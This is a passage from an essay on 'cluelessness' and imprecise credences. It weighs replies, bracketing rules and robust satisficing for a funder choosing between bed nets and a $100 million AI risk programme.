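### Replies to the argument

Nate Soares argues that people can't avoid exact credences in practice, because every choice is a bet. If someone held a gun to your head and made you name the minute at which something would happen, you would have to pick one. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose doesn't give you an impartial reason to prefer one option. Kollin and colleagues add that when evidence is this poor, a person's choices may be too unstable to reveal an exact credence. These answers are fair, but they don't help a funder who must spend the money.

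Gregory Lewis appeals to forecasting. People do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so their hunches about which actions do good probably carry some information too. Very little would be enough. Suppose the $100 million programme either lowers or raises the risk by one basis point, and the donor's hunch that it lowers the risk has a probability a of being right. The programme saves

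800,000 × (2a − 1)

present lives in expectation, which is more than the nets' 20,000 once a exceeds 51.25%. DiGiovanni replies that nobody has direct evidence that such hunches track the truth. Forecasters earn their record on questions that resolve within a few years, whereas hunches about the whole future might mostly reflect which arguments a community happens to find interesting. If so, a is itself imprecise, and a range from 45% to 60% would leave the donor where they started.

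Lewis and Carl Shulman also think that people who use exact credences make better decisions. DiGiovanni says this begs the question, because judging decisions as better requires a measure, and the obvious measures use exact probabilities to average results.

Another reply is that unforeseen effects cancel out even for AI. William MacAskill thinks the chance of unexpected good balances the chance of unexpected harm, leaving only the effects people can estimate. DiGiovanni answers that each newly discovered consideration should change what people expect from the undiscovered ones, so the two chances no longer balance. Robi Rahman, a reader, called this good news, because anyone who knows which way their estimate is biased can correct it. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence of bias points in several directions, which differs from having no evidence.

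Greaves and MacAskill accept for the sake of argument that credences might be imprecise, but deny that a reasonable set of probability functions would be wide enough to matter. They don't think it would include any function on which AI risk work saves as little as 0.001 expected lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this badly underestimates the chance of backfiring. The size of the future can't settle the disagreement, because it multiplies harm as much as benefit. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population figure, $100 would save 100 expected lives if the work lowers the risk, and lose 100 if it raises the risk by the same amount. Their argument therefore requires that the work lower the risk on every reasonable probability function.

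That is easier to believe of some projects than of AI safety as a whole. Byrnes imagines two equally skilled teams about to play an unfamiliar board game. One studies the rulebook for an hour while the other watches television. The first team's plans might backfire, but he would still bet on that team. He thinks most technical safety research is useful on some plausible views and harmless on the rest. One example is studying what happens if a cosmic ray flips a bit in an AI's goal and turns "minimise suffering" into "maximise suffering". MichaelStJules agrees that such research is mostly harmless if nobody publishes it, but thinks publishing it could help or hurt depending on who reads it. A funder could apply Byrnes's distinction by asking how each project might do harm, instead of whether safety work in general does.

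Richard Ngo objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet they are presumably not clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that the difference is one of degree. In ordinary life people understand the relevant causes fairly well or have succeeded in similar situations, and options become impossible to compare only when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. This answer is reasonable, but it gives no precise boundary between the two cases, and comparison might still be possible for some AI projects with limited aims.

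The argument applies equally to bed nets, animal welfare, saving the money and doing nothing, so critics of AI safety can't use it to recommend nets on impartial grounds. Some philosophers, including Richard Chappell, conclude that one of its premises must be false, because they think some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can see an action's total consequences directly, so an intuition about them is only as good as the reasons behind it.

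The Effective Altruism Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The winner, Elliott Thornley, attacked the argument's conclusion. Under standard assumptions, if an option isn't best under any function in the set, choosing at random among other options does better under every function. The coin toss that saved 1,000 more lives than splitting the money between nets and the AI programme is an example. Thornley's argument rules out some bad options, but it doesn't settle the choice between nets and the programme, because each is best under some functions.

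Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed making preferences a matter of degree. One of his measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The programme's range runs from 800,000 lives lost to 2.4 million saved, and nets always save 20,000, so the score is

(800,000 − 20,000) / 1,600,000 ≈ 0.49

in favour of the programme. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the edges of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. If the programme might raise the risk by 3 basis points instead of 1, the score falls to about −0.01, slightly in favour of nets.

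The three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni himself, said that the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three had already published work defending or building on cluelessness, so their reaction is weak evidence of how a neutral reader would judge the essays.

### Bracketing

Many people feel that a donor should ignore effects that nobody can assess. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into two rules, which they call bracketing. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor sets aside each person for whom they are clueless about which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. Under top-down bracketing, the donor finds the largest groups whose total welfare they aren't clueless about, and favors an option if it is better for all of those groups.

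The rules can give different verdicts. Suppose an action will certainly leave one person 1 unit worse off. It will also give 10 units to one of two other people and take 5 from the other, but the donor has no idea which of them will gain.

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the second person gains | −1 | +10 | −5 | +4 |
| If the third person gains | −1 | −5 | +10 | +4 |

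Under the bottom-up rule, the donor sets aside the second and third person, being clueless about each of them, and rejects the action for the sake of the first. Under the top-down rule, the donor counts all three and accepts it. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down rule because the action does more good whatever happens. An essay that shared second place in the competition defends the bottom-up rule, arguing that reasons to help come from individuals, not from totals.

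Both rules favour nets over the $100 million programme. The people who get nets are better off under every function, but the programme might raise the risk, so it leaves nobody better off under every function. Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work aimed at the far future. Top-down bracketing could still favour an AI safety programme that lowered present people's risk by more than 0.025 basis points under every function, because that programme would be better than nets for present people as a group.

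Bracketing can rank options in a circle, though Kollin and colleagues offer a version for sequences of choices that avoids giving up value for nothing. Actions also change who will be born, so it is unclear how to compare a future person's welfare under two options if that person exists under only one. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting regions of space and time instead of people. DiGiovanni, a co-author, doubts that the best-justified versions of bracketing will give many verdicts, since bed nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

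### Acceptable results across many models

Mogensen and David Thorstad consider a less demanding aim, robust satisficing, in *Tough enough? Robust satisficing as a decision norm for long-term policy analysis* (2022). It means looking for an option whose results are acceptable across a wide range of models, rather than the one with the highest expected value under a single model.

As with Ben-Haim's similar rule, the choice depends on what counts as acceptable. If the $100 million must save at least 10,000 present lives, nets meet that threshold under every function and the programme meets it across about 75% of its range. If the threshold is 100,000, nets never meet it and the programme does across about 72% of its range. These shares aren't probabilities, so the rule is easiest to apply when one option is acceptable under every model and the others are not.

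Thorstad and Mogensen argued in 2020 that people can use heuristics to compare actions without estimating their total value, and criticised decision rules based on imprecise credences as too permissive. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic supplies an impartial reason only if we have some grounds to think it tracks total consequences. A funder could use robust satisficing to avoid results it would regard as failures, without claiming that the method tracks total consequences.

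### What a funder would do

| Position | Advice to a funder |
|---|---|
| Exact credences | Estimate as many indirect effects as possible, including harmful ones, and fund the option with the highest expected value |
| Unawareness argument | Stop expecting impartial altruism to pick an option, and choose by other values, such as honesty or compassion |
| Bracketing | Fund nets, or AI work that helps present people under every function |
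| Robust satisficing | Set a minimum result and fund the option that reaches it under the most models |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Be wary of measures that mainly postpone failures, and consider limits on AI research or hardware |

Some funders respond to doubts about whether direct work helps or harms by paying for knowledge and skills instead. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that whenever he investigated an AI-related project, he concluded it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive", so he mostly funded research and talent pipelines. Byrnes thought this uncertainty applied more to AI governance, Muehlhauser's field, than to technical research. Talent pipelines could also be net-negative, since the people they train may go on to make AI more capable.

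DiGiovanni doubts that saving money or doing more research would escape his argument, but he doesn't say that everyone should stop working on AI risk. A funder could continue because nobody has proposed anything better. He asks only that the funder give this reason instead of claiming that the work is good in expectation, because the funder would then be more open to a better option if one appeared.
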